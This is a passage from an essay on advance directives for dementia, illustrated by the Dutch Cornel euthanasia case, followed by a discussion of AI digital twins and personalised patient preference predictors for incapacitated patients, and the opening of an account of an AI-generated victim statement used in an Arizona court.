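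Two independent doctors agreed with Arends that the legal conditions for euthanasia were met. In April 2016 Arends put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her why. When Arends later injected the drug that was to put her into a coma, Mrs Cornel sat up. Her family held her while Arends finished, and she died at the age of 74.

### The acquittal and the Supreme Court's reasoning

The review committee found that the 2015 wording had two incompatible readings. Mrs Cornel might have meant the document to replace a spoken request once she could no longer make one. Or she might have assumed that she would always make the request herself, in which case nobody could make it for her. Since death is irreversible, the committee thought Arends should have chosen the narrower reading. It also thought she should have stopped when her patient sat up.

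Prosecutors then charged Arends, the first doctor to face a criminal court under the 2002 euthanasia law. The district court in The Hague acquitted her in 2019. *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019) explains that the judges found the directive clear enough in the context of the patient's conversations with her doctors, husband and daughter. The judges saw no point in requiring spoken confirmation from someone who no longer understood what euthanasia was.

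The case then went to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands to clarify the law. The court's *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation* (2019) notes that such an appeal has no legal consequences for the people involved, so Arends's acquittal would stand whatever the judges decided. In April 2020 they upheld the district court's reasoning.

In its English summary of the rulings, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) sets several conditions for acting on a written request. The patient must have asked specifically for euthanasia in the event of advanced dementia that leaves her unable to express her will. Doctors may use evidence of her intentions beyond the wording of the request to interpret it. They may not carry it out if her present words or behaviour show that her condition isn't the one she had in mind. She must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect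 of improvement, and the doctor has reason to consult two independent colleagues instead of the usual one.

Dutch law therefore gives the now-self a near veto. A doctor could not lawfully perform euthanasia on a patient as contented as Margo, even if she had signed a directive requesting it. Asscher and van de Vathorst think this is a mistake. In their view, which is close to Dworkin's, a directive should morally prevail even when the patient shows no sign of suffering.

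### Dworkin's argument for the earlier decision

Dworkin would let Margo die. He starts by asking why we let competent adults make choices that are bad for them. He thinks the best reason is that making our own choices, even poor ones, allows each of us to shape a life according to our own values. The usual answer is that people know their own interests best, but as Dworkin points out in *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), we also let people smoke when they agree that they shouldn't.

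Dworkin's next premise is that someone with serious dementia has lost this ability. She may be able to choose her lunch, but she can't judge how a decision fits into her life as a whole. Her present wishes therefore can't cancel the decision she made when she had the ability. That decision stands unless she changed her mind before she lost it. Dworkin calls the right to have such earlier decisions respected precedent autonomy.

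Dworkin defends the authority of earlier wishes with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions. If the man is dying after an accident and begs for blood while clear-headed, doctors should give it to him, because he has changed his mind. But if the accident has also deranged him, and he would be appalled after recovering to learn that he had been given a transfusion, Dworkin thinks that giving him blood would violate his autonomy, even though he is begging for it.

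One objection is that the Witness will recover and regret the transfusion, whereas Margo will never regret being alive. Dworkin replies that regret can't be what matters, because we would give blood to a clear-headed man who asked for it even if we knew he would regret it tomorrow. But this shows only that future regret is not enough to justify refusing him. For Margo, Dworkin also needs to show that losing the capacity to decide is enough to justify refusing treatment when there will be no regret, and his example doesn't show that.

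*Life's Dominion* adds an argument about what is good for Margo. People have experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal or avoiding pain, which matter because of how they feel. They also have critical interests in achieving what they value, whether or not they experience the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the example of a sailor who cares about preserving his wooden boat. It makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thinks Margo's critical interest in not ending her life with dementia likewise survives after she has forgotten it, and outweighs her pleasure in painting.

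The boat is an easy case, however, because preserving it takes nothing from the dead sailor, whereas letting Margo die would deprive her of everything she now enjoys.

With Mrs Cornel, the two kinds of interest didn't conflict if her doctors were right about her suffering. It is harder to identify the decision that Dworkin would have us respect. He requires evidence that the patient made a decision with her present circumstances in mind. If Mrs Cornel decided that she should have euthanasia once she needed a nursing home, that decision stands. If she decided only that she would choose the moment herself, she left no decision for anyone to carry out after she lost the ability to choose. She also wanted a doctor to act, whereas Margo, in her imagined directive, asks doctors to leave her alone. Someone who accepts precedent autonomy can still think that it gives a patient less claim to a doctor's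 action than to being left alone, and no Dutch doctor is obliged to perform euthanasia.

### Dresser's defence of the present patient

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser rejects giving the then-self priority. She argued in 1986 that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so it should serve the patient who will live with it. Her later reply, *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995), argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death if patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. Margo clearly can, so Dresser would want doctors to treat her pneumonia.

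She also doubts that people can foresee what they will want. *Advance Euthanasia Directives in the Spotlight* (Miller, Dresser and Kim, 2018), which discusses the Dutch case, observes that it is hard to imagine living with dementia, and harder still to say when it would become worse than death. People often write these directives after a diagnosis, when the disease may already be affecting their judgement. The philosopher Emily Walsh goes further and calls dementia a transformative experience that changes the standards by which a person will judge it, so someone who despises children's television now may be happy watching it later.

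Wijsbek and Nys answer that Mrs Cornel knew what to expect. She had watched her mother's decline, two of her brothers had also died of Alzheimer's, and her own life in the nursing home was as bad as she had feared. They also argue that dementia differs from other changes that people adapt to. Someone who starts using a wheelchair may compare her new life with her old fears and decide she was wrong. A person with severe dementia can't make that comparison, so her contentment is not a change of mind.

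Some people dread the contentment itself. Wijsbek and Nys quote the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who says that being happy with the *Teletubbies* would be the culmination of the horror for him. His directive would not rest on a mistaken forecast. But if someone refuses treatment because she expects to be miserable, and she turns out to be content, like Margo, her forecast was wrong. The strength of the objection from foresight therefore depends on what the person feared when writing the directive, which few people write down.

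Dresser's approach doesn't automatically rule out euthanasia for Mrs Cornel, because a patient in constant distress may have little interest in living longer. But it gives much more weight to "not now" than Arends did. Arends told the committee that what her patient expressed during the injection was irrelevant because the patient was no longer competent. Miller and colleagues object that the system left one doctor free to decide whether deceiving and restraining a patient was justified.

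### Jaworska on patients who still have values

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts Dworkin's idea that a patient's present wishes lose their authority below some level of capacity, but she sets that level much lower. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (Jaworska, 1999), she disputes his claim that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests. Dworkin's notion of autonomy combines the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them, and Alzheimer's often destroys the second first. A woman may still care about her family but be too confused to arrange a visit. Jaworska thinks others should then help her act on her values, because she still holds them.

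Her argument needs a way to tell valuing from merely wanting. Carter summarises three signs of valuing. People think they are right to value what they value, they would think less of themselves if they failed to live up to it, and they care about it for more than the experience it gives them. Carter suggests that Dworkin could respond by comparing a patient with dementia to someone on a powerful drug, who may express values with great conviction that we wouldn't treat as authentically his. Carter rejects that response because illness and other upheavals often change what people care about, and a change of character doesn't make the new preferences any less theirs. Carter would overrule the directive if a painless treatment would save a life like Margo's.

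It is hard to tell whether Margo passes Jaworska's test. Firlik's description shows that she enjoyed painting, but not whether she was ashamed of a picture that came out badly, or thought painting was worth doing on days when it gave her no pleasure. If she only enjoyed it, the argument from values doesn't protect her. Jaworska's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reason to treat such a patient: a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life, while the patient's interest in surviving is vital.

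Mrs Cornel showed more of the signs. She handed out tasks to the other residents as if they were her pupils and became upset when they ignored her. When staff found that she had soiled another resident's floor, she hurried away, ashamed. She searched for her husband every night. She seems to have kept her attachment to him and her sense of how a teacher should behave. On Jaworska's view, these values gave her a claim to be heard, though we can't tell from them whether "I want to die" or "not now" expressed them better. The review committee made a similar point about a smaller decision, saying that a patient who can't understand euthanasia may still be able to refuse a needle.

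### Whether the directive's author is the same person

All of this assumes that the earlier self and the present self are the same person. Severe dementia leaves little of the psychological connectedness that Parfit thought mattered in survival. Dresser used this idea to argue that a directive may be one person's order about how to treat another. The philosopher Allen Buchanan called this the slavery argument, according to *Descendants and Advance Directives*. Dworkin admits that many of his conclusions would fail if the argument were right.

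Buchanan replies in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* (1988) that dementia severe enough to break the connection has also destroyed some of what makes a human being a person, so there is no second person whose rights the directive could violate. In a later book with Dan Brock, he argued that the earlier person has "something like a property right" over the body and life she leaves behind, much as people can decide what will happen to their corpses.

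The weak point in Buchanan's reply is the comparison with a corpse, because Margo can still enjoy painting. Even if she no longer counts as a person in the philosophers' sense, she can feel pleasure and fear, and prior ownership doesn't usually give people the right to end a contented creature's life. The reply works better for a patient who is permanently unconscious. It doesn't apply to patients in the middle stages of dementia, who still have enough memory and purpose to be persons on any reasonable view. But they probably also have enough to be the same people they were before, so the slavery argument is weak in their case for a different reason.

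Wijsbek and Nys avoid the dilemma by tying identity to the living human being. They say Mrs Cornel was still Mrs Cornel, even though she was no longer the person she had been. Dutch law has to rest on something like this view, because otherwise no directive could be valid.

The objection has an awkward consequence for twins. A good twin of Mrs Cornel as she was in 2012 would reproduce more of her old opinions and recollections than she could in 2016. If resemblance to her earlier self gave authority, the program would have a better claim to speak for her than she did. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to base authority on something other than resemblance, although whole-brain copies make the question harder.

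### What a twin can add to a directive

Unlike Mrs Cornel's directive, a twin made from her letters and medical conversations in early 2015 could answer questions. The review committee might have asked it whether she meant to be spared the nursing home even if she could no longer ask, or what she would want if she turned out to be happy there. The twin could give reasons for its answers and respond to a relative who disagreed.

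The Supreme Court's ruling leaves some room for such help, since doctors may use other evidence of a patient's intentions to interpret what she wrote. A twin could find a forgotten email in which she explained her phrase about the time being ripe. The email would then be the evidence, and the doctor should read it directly. Without such a source, the twin's answer would be a prediction based on what else she had said and on what people like her tend to say. Tests so far suggest that twins often rely more on the latter.

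A twin could also produce an answer where Mrs Cornel had none. She may have copied her geriatrician's advice into the form without noticing the conflict, and never decided between the two readings. A twin asked to choose would usually choose, and its fluent explanation would make it look as if she had settled the matter in 2015.

Dworkin distinguishes precedent autonomy, which rests on a patient's actual past decisions, from speculation about what she would have chosen. He thinks such speculation can help show only what is in her best interests, because autonomy lets a person construct her own life and does not let others construct the one they think most consistent with her character. A twin's answer to a question the patient never considered is speculation of this kind, even if the twin is always right. Most people with dementia have left no relevant decision, and predicting their choices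 raises further problems.

Mrs Cornel signed a document appointing her husband and daughter to make sure doctors took her request seriously. If she had also named a twin and said which questions it could answer, her family would have had a reason to consult it beyond its accuracy. But her husband could also see how she was living in 2016 and be moved by it.

A twin may be most useful for addressing the objection from foresight. Suppose Margo's family built a twin of her then-self and told it how she lived now, with her painting and her evident happiness. It might reply that she had only been afraid of misery, which would be some evidence that her directive was never meant for this situation, or it might reply, like den Hartogh, that this was exactly what she dreaded, which would be some evidence that it was. Nobody could check its answer by asking her, so the family would need to know how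 well the twin had predicted her reactions to unwelcome news while she was still competent.

If the family trusted the twin completely, they would know what Margo wanted before her dementia. Dresser could accept this, since she never denied that Margo might have wanted to die in these circumstances. She argued that the earlier wish should not decide what happens to Margo now. A twin that argues well could make this objection easy to forget, because the family would hear the old Margo making her case in her own style, while the present Margo could not answer.

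### The effect of the training date

Whoever builds a twin must also choose which years of the person's life it learns from. In an ordinary survey, this choice affects accuracy, since people change. With dementia, it can determine whether the twin expresses the person's earlier wishes or their present ones.

A twin trained on Mrs Cornel's records up to 2012 would probably have asked for euthanasia when she could no longer live at home. With records up to January 2015, it might have insisted on choosing the time itself. Records from her last months at home would have included a conversation in which she told her family doctor that euthanasia was going too far, then said "All right, maybe then" when the doctor mentioned a nursing home. A twin trained on recordings from the nursing home might have said both that it wanted to die and that things weren't that bad yet. No date clearly separates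 the healthy woman from the patient, because she became forgetful about five years before her diagnosis.

The choice matters even when the person was competent throughout. Imagine Ruth, who is 79 and has severe dementia. She sings with the other residents and seems happy. She has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. At 50, after her father's death from dementia, she told her daughters she would refuse antibiotics in his condition. At 70, after years of volunteering at a day centre, she told them she had been too harsh and would want treatment as long as she was enjoying herself. She signed nothing on either occasion.

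Her daughters consult two digital twins. The one trained on her data up to the age of 50 predicts that she would refuse the antibiotics, and the one trained on her data up to 70 predicts that she would accept them. Each may be perfectly accurate about her at the age when its data ends, so a better fidelity score can't settle the disagreement.

Reversing the example helps show how the theories differ. Suppose Ruth wanted treatment at 50 but had decided by 70 that she would refuse it. The table gives the likely advice in each version.

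| Theory | Refused at 50, accepted at 70 | Accepted at 50, refused at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Treat | Let her die |
| Dresser | Treat | Treat |
| Jaworska | Treat | Treat, if her present values favour living |
| Buchanan, if she is no longer a person | Treat | Let her die |

Dworkin follows the later twin in both versions because Ruth was entitled to change her mind at 70. But he would want to know whether she had made a decision or only a remark over dinner, since a remark doesn't become a decision when the twin repeats it firmly. If neither conversation was a decision, he would use both twins only as evidence of her critical interests, and the later one would still be the better guide to the values she ended with.

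Dresser starts with the woman who is singing, and would not need either twin to see that treatment is good for her. Jaworska would look for what Ruth values now. The later twin might suggest what to look for, such as her attachment to the people at the day centre, but only Ruth's behaviour could show whether she still cared about them. For Buchanan, the right belongs to the earlier person, who can revise her instructions as long as she is still a person. Someone who thinks Ruth has become a different person, who still has rights, would ignore both twins.

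None of them gives the final decision to the twin of Ruth at 50. Parfit describes a case in which someone might defer to an earlier self. A young Russian with socialist ideals, who will one day inherit large estates, signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks her when he is older. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists. At 50, Ruth could have made her daughters promise something similar. But when she was 70 and could explain why she had changed her mind, they would have had little reason to follow a simulation of her younger self instead of her. The simulation doesn't gain a better claim to speak for her when she falls ill nine years later.

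Using all the data doesn't avoid the choice between earlier and later wishes. If most of Ruth's emails date from her forties, a twin trained on the whole archive may give the answer she later withdrew, even if nobody decided to prefer it. Or it may blend her earlier and later answers and request antibiotics only by mouth, which she never wanted at any age. At the least, a developer should tell the family what period the data covers and let them see when the person wrote the passages an answer is based on.

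It is safest to consult a twin about dementia while the person it simulates can still correct it. The twin could go through a draft directive with her and look for cases the wording doesn't cover, such as a happy life in a nursing home, or a day when she can no longer ask for what she wants. Her answers would then be her own dated decisions. In January 2015, Mrs Cornel's doctor could have asked her what should happen if she never came to think the time was ripe.

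## Predicting the treatment choices of patients who cannot be asked

S, a 26-year-old woman, collapses at home. An ambulance crew revives her, but the lack of oxygen has severely injured her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no written instructions. Her husband and her parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) use her case to argue for an AI model that would predict her choice.

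Unlike Mrs Cornel, S has left no document for her doctors to interpret and cannot say "not now", so they turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who decides for her. In many countries the surrogate is supposed to decide as the patient would have if able, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a question of fact, what the patient would have decided in these circumstances, and a moral claim, that others should act on the answer. A predictor can help only with the question of fact. If nobody can answer that question, the surrogate decides according to the patient's best interests instead.

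### How often relatives are wrong

Researchers test surrogates by describing an illness to a competent patient and to a relative, and asking each separately what treatment the patient would want. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 such studies and found that surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them. The 68% figure is an average, so some surrogates do much better or worse, but *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) presents it as a level that surrogates rarely exceed.

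Surrogates' own values probably cause some of the errors. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which surrogates' assumptions about life with dementia seemed to affect whether they recommended life-sustaining treatment. A husband who would hate to live with dementia may sincerely report that his wife would hate it too.

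Making these decisions is also painful. In a 2011 review, Wendler and Annette Rid found that at least a third of surrogates suffered emotionally from it, often for months and sometimes for years. Many felt guilty or doubted that they had decided correctly.

### From survey averages to a model of one patient

In 2014 Rid and Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor based on a large survey. People would say what treatment they would want in various medical situations and give facts such as their age, gender and insurance status. A program would learn how these facts relate to the answers and use the pattern to predict the choices of patients who had never taken the survey. If most young women with S's background would refuse tube feeding in her condition, the program would predict that S would too. Earp and colleagues cite findings that such a program might be more accurate than most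 relatives.

Critics objected that this prediction would depend on what other women want. S might be an exception, and even if she weren't, her age and gender would not be her reasons for refusing.

Rid and Wendler then joined Earp and others in proposing the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. This would be a language model fine-tuned on material by or about one patient, which makes it a digital twin with a medical purpose. The material could include her emails, social media posts, health records and transcripts of her conversations with doctors. She could also answer questions about hypothetical illnesses during a routine check-up, or play a game in which she trades one value against another, revealing priorities she couldn't easily state. After she lost capacity, relatives could add what they knew. Developers could also start from a model trained on population surveys, which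 would combine the two proposals. They could train the model more times on medical material than on, say, her shopping history, to give the medical material more weight.

Earp and colleagues want the model to predict which treatment the patient would choose and how she would want others to reach the decision, including how much say her family should have. They also want it to estimate how strong and how certain these preferences are. S, for example, might care more about sparing her parents a dispute than about the feeding itself, and a surrogate would want to know that.

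The P4 would advise the surrogate, who would keep whatever authority the law provides. "The AI need not be followed blindly," Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the proposers, told Kusterbeck. Ideally, each patient would agree in advance to the use of a P4 and say which data it may use and how much its predictions should count. For patients who never agreed, Earp and colleagues list several options, such as asking the surrogate for permission or using only public material, but don't choose between them. S is presumably one of these patients, since few people have considered the matter by age 26.

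### What the tests have measured

When Earp and colleagues made their proposal, nobody had tested a P4. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had criticised the idea, later helped to build something close to it. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) compares several machine-learning methods, using data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prototype's average accuracy was up to 70.6%. The prototype's developers describe this as equal to or better than typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy. But those estimates come from other studies, so the result doesn't show that the program would have been more accurate than the participants' own relatives. The prototype also wasn't a language model fine-tuned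 on one person's writing.

Language models have reached similar scores from small samples of a person's choices. Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* used data from a discrete choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between treatments that differ in a few listed features. GPT-4 predicted about 70% of choices correctly in two experiments. In a third, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten and then levelled off. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, adds that earlier scores of about 70% came from data in which people had similar preferences, so it remained unclear whether a model could predict the choices of people who differ from one another, which is what a P4 is for. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

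In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) let people train a proxy themselves. Their 15 participants in Singapore were all at least 40, and six could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them. Each participant first told the system which daily activities and goals of care mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, and decided in each whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They saw the system's recommendation and its reasons only after deciding, and could correct it before the next scenario.

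The participants said they agreed with the recommendation in 65 of the 75 cases, or 86.7%. The National University of Singapore, which is developing a P4 as a "patient co-pilot", reports this figure on its project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, as the agreement between participants and an early prototype. The figure overstates how well the system predicted their choices, because participants said whether they agreed only after reading the system's argument. In nine of the 65 cases, the system had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person then accepted the recommendation. The system matched participants' original choices in only 56 cases, or 74.7%.

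Even the score of 74.7% depends little on knowledge of individuals. The paper lists every participant's choices, and always predicting the most common choice in each scenario would have matched 53 of them, three fewer than the system did. That rule has the advantage of using the group's own answers, but the small gap is similar to the results of the Twin-2K-500 studies, in which twins did little better than an average.

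Nine of the 15 participants also changed at least one of their stated preferences, usually their goals of care or their tolerance of pain and cost. One lowered both tolerance ratings from 5 to 1 after a scenario about long dependency in a nursing home. Some of these changes were attempts to steer the system. Others suggest that people were still working out what they wanted, in which case they had no settled preference for the system to find at the start.

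Earp and colleagues also draw hope from the interview twins that Park and colleagues built, which they say are about 85% accurate. They write that a P4 with that accuracy would be much better than most surrogates. But the 85% is normalised accuracy, while the surrogates' 68% is a plain rate of agreement. The current interview twins score 69.4% on that plain measure. The twins and surrogates answered different questions, so these two figures don't show that they are equally good, but they also give no evidence that twins are much better.

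### Why no test reaches the real case

All these studies compare predictions with the answers of people who could speak, but a P4 is meant for people who can't. In their review, Earp and colleagues explain why its predictions about these patients are hard to check. There may be no record of what the patient wanted. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she can never confirm that they were right. If she recovers, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before, because a serious illness can change what a person values.

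They recommend testing predictors and surrogates on the same imaginary cases. Researchers could also study people who are about to lose capacity, and compare predictions made from earlier data with what these people say just before losing it and, if possible, after recovering it. This test would be closer to the real situation, though it would still measure what people say while competent.

The comparison between predictors and surrogates still partly holds despite this difficulty, because the 68% also comes from imaginary cases. If a predictor clearly beat relatives on the same questions, we could reasonably expect it to keep some of that advantage in the hospital. We wouldn't know how much, because volunteers differ from the patients who most need a predictor. Of Sim and colleagues' 15 participants, 13 already knew something about planning their future care. Someone like S has probably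 never discussed tube feeding, so a P4 would have less relevant material about her, and its score on better-prepared people would overstate its accuracy for her.

It is also unclear what would count as a correct answer. The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether a P4 should predict what the patient would choose or what would best fit her values. Earp and colleagues prefer the second. If a patient refused an intravenous drug only because she had a morbid fear of needles, they wouldn't want the P4 to repeat the refusal. But suppose a volunteer in a test refuses the drug for this reason and the P4 recommends it. The recommendation would be scored as an error, even though the P4's designers might consider it a success. Unless the volunteer can say whether the recommendation reflects what she cares about, nobody can tell whether the model has captured her values or replaced them with others.

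### Reasons, social media and the family

Critics of both predictors argue that respecting a patient means basing decisions on her own reasons. Starke and Jox doubted that a language model could understand the personal reasoning behind a preference. Earp and colleagues reply in the review that it doesn't have to, and that surrogates often don't know the reasons either. If a grandfather wants no treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, knowing this helps his family even if they don't know why he wants it.

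The reply works well if Grandpa told somebody what he wanted, because his word is enough. It works less well if a model inferred what he wanted, because his reasons are then one of the few ways to check the inference. Earp and colleagues have a better answer for that case: a P4 could point to evidence. They imagine a man called John writing in a 1990 email that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, like his friend's father after a stroke. John's relatives could read the email and judge how seriously he meant it.

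Critics have objected to the plan to use social media because people post the version of their lives that they want others to see. Earp and colleagues answer that a P4 could rely on interviews, questionnaires and health records instead. They add that people also try to make a good impression when they discuss future care with a doctor, for instance by emphasising family or religion over personal freedom. Some research suggests that people who feel able to show their true selves online post more often and more emotionally, so developers might be able to tell whose posts are sincere. But even a sincere post about a holiday is weak evidence of whether someone would want a ventilator. Earp and colleagues' more practical suggestions are that patients should decide in advance which kinds of data the model may use, and that a hospital could run it on its own computers to keep the data private.

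Other critics fear that a P4 could weaken the family's role. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, published in Bioethics Today, warns that if a P4 worked as well as its proposers hope, surrogates and doctors might have a moral or even legal duty to follow it. Relatives could then no longer choose what they thought was best for the patient. A relative who disagreed with the prediction might also feel obliged to prove it wrong.

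Earp and colleagues reply that families could decline to use a P4, though using it should be the default if the patient had wanted it. Human surrogates and clinicians would remain responsible. Relatives already have to defend their views when they disagree with doctors, and a conflicting prediction might help them notice that their own grief or finances were influencing them. The 2024 proposal also cites a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning how often surrogates don't know what patients want.

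Making the tool optional protects families from pressure, but it also limits how much the tool can improve decisions. Relatives who feel certain have the least reason to consult it, even though they may be wrong. One of the review's anonymous referees thought that even an optional P4 would make surrogates feel obliged to use it. Earp and colleagues accept the risk and propose small trials to measure this pressure before hospitals adopt the tool widely. The case for a P4 is strongest for patients who have no relative or friend to decide for them, because it would not replace anyone.

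### Whether a correct prediction respects autonomy

A more basic objection is that substituted judgment has little to do with autonomy. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that patients exercise autonomy by deciding for themselves, so giving them the right treatment is not the same as respecting their autonomy. Suppose a doctor secretly gives a competent patient a placebo, reasonably believing that the patient would prefer it. The treatment may fit the patient's values perfectly, but the doctor has still bypassed the patient's decision. If matching a patient's values were enough to respect autonomy, Annoni says, the deception would be acceptable.

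In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (2025), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answer that an incapacitated patient, unlike a competent one, can't be asked. A patient's choice comes first if she can make one. If she can't, they would follow her advance directive or, failing that, the values she held while competent. They describe respect for autonomy as a spectrum, on which acting on her former values ranks below following her choice but above acting only on other people's view of her interests. They point out that ordinary practices such as emergency treatment of unconscious patients would be wrong under Annoni's stricter standard.

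The reply succeeds against the placebo example because it explains why deception is wrong even when it fits the patient's values. But it does not show that acting on a prediction gives S any part in the decision. In David Enoch's terms, the prediction may protect her from treatment that conflicts with her deepest commitments, but it can't give her the final say. That protection is a strong reason to want an accurate prediction. Annoni could accept this reason under another name, since he thinks a P4 might be justified because it honours a patient's identity or relieves her family. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes using predicted preferences to improve decisions about a patient's best interests.

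### Marchegiani's search tool

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, leaves aside what autonomy requires and asks what a P4 would add to the patient's records. A P4's answer is meant to be accurate and based on evidence about the particular patient. If her messages contain relevant evidence, such as a conversation about life support, her family would do better to read it themselves. Fine-tuning can strip away the date, the recipient and any sign that she was joking, which Marchegiani compares to a game of broken telephone.

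If the messages contain nothing relevant, the model relies on patterns from its general training. Perhaps people who order Chinese food and watch horror films are more likely to refuse life support. A prediction based on that pattern might be right about S, but it would rely on data about strangers, just as the survey-based predictor does. It would also mislead her family more, because it would come from a model trained on her own words and might sound like her.

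Marchegiani therefore proposes a patient preference retriever. It would search the patient's digital records for passages relevant to the decision and show them word for word, with their date, source and context. It would sort the passages into those for and against a treatment, and the family and doctors would draw the conclusion.

This is a clear improvement when the records contain something like John's email. The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence is many small clues. S may have written about her faith, her fear of dependence and her admiration for an aunt who cared for a disabled child, without ever mentioning tube feeding. Marchegiani counts statements about religion and attitudes to risk as relevant evidence, but somebody still has to work out what they imply for this treatment. Surrogates struggle with that step too, and a model might do it better. The retriever would also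 be interpreting the evidence whenever it classified a passage as supporting one side.

A P4 could be useful in such cases if it showed the passages first and kept its prediction separate. Relatives could then form their own view before seeing the prediction. If it found no relevant passages, it should report that and give no personal prediction.

### Predictions the patient has signed

Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested using a P4 earlier, while the person can still answer. It would fill in a draft advance directive with its predictions, and the person would approve or change each one, perhaps with family present. *Beyond presumed autonomy* (Milian and Bhattacharyya, 2025) proposes a similar AI-assisted living will.

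Suppose the draft covers 20 medical situations and the model gets 14 right, about the accuracy found in the tests above. The woman reads it carefully and changes the other six answers. The directive she signs states her own decision in all 20 situations, because she has approved every answer. It would have the same authority if every answer had been wrong and she had rewritten them all. If she had never seen the draft, her doctors would have only evidence of what she would decide, even if all 20 predictions were correct.

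In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler (2026) hold that predictions, however much personal data they use, differ in kind from preferences that a patient has formed, thought about and authorised for later use. They want more investment in digital tools that help people plan their care.

A patient can authorise a predictor in several ways, and they have different consequences:

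| What she did while competent | What its answer is later | If the answer misjudges her |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Evidence for her surrogate | Better evidence overrides it |
| Agreed that others may consult it | Evidence she wanted them to consider | Better evidence overrides it |
| Signed particular answers | Her own advance decision | It stands unless she changed her mind while competent |
| Told her surrogate to follow it on certain new questions | A prediction that she chose to rely on | Her surrogate has her instruction to follow it, within the limits she set |

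The last arrangement relies most on the model, because she accepts answers she has not seen. Since a program can't be a legal agent, she has to give her instruction to a human surrogate, and it should specify which questions the model may not answer. Her instruction may also have less legal force than she expects. Sim and colleagues note that advance care plans are not legally binding in Singapore, where doctors deciding about resuscitation must consider the patient's best interests.

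Signed answers also have a weakness, because a draft can influence the person who is supposed to correct it. Sim and colleagues' system contradicted its users' choices 19 times, and in nine of those cases the users came to agree with it. A good argument may have persuaded them, or they may have deferred to a fluent explanation. Few Habermolt users ever corrected what their agents wrote. If a patient approves a long draft without much thought, the model's mistakes become part of a document that her doctors will treat as her decision.

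She should therefore answer each question before she sees the prediction, as Sim and colleagues' participants did. If the prediction differs from hers and she changes her answer, someone should ask her again a few weeks later without showing her the model's argument. If she gives the new answer again, that is better evidence that she holds that view.

Earp and colleagues doubt that planning alone can solve the problem. Decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write directives, and a review they cite found no evidence that planning brings patients' care closer to their goals. More people might finish a directive if they only had to spend half an hour correcting a draft. But a hospital might still be unable to find the document at three in the morning, and a draft wouldn't help S, who never made a directive. In her case, a prediction can only be evidence, and her husband and parents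 would still have to decide how to use it.

For patients who do sign, the draft would be worth keeping along with the final version. If a doctor can see that the model predicted a patient would accept a ventilator, and that she crossed this out and gave her reason, he knows that she considered the question and why she refused.

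## A dead man's statement to an Arizona court

S's husband and parents would be deciding for someone who is still alive, whereas the Arizona case involved a dead man. In May 2025, more than three years after his death, a judge watched an AI video in which the man spoke to his killer, and then sentenced the killer to ten and a half years in prison. In September 2026 an appeal court threw out the sentence because of the video.

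On 13 November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran. The two drivers had stopped at a red light, and Pelkey had got out of his truck and walked towards Horcasitas's car, according to the Copper Courier. A jury convicted Horcasitas in 2023, but the court set the verdicts aside because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. In March 2025 a second jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

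Before sentencing, a victim's relatives can give the judge a victim impact statement about how the crime has affected them. Arizona accepts these statements in any digital format. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had struggled to write hers, and decided that her brother should have one too. She wrote his words, and software generated his face and voice. No model predicted what Pelkey would say, so the video was not a digital twin. Gault (2026) reports in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* that Wales meant the video to influence the sentence.

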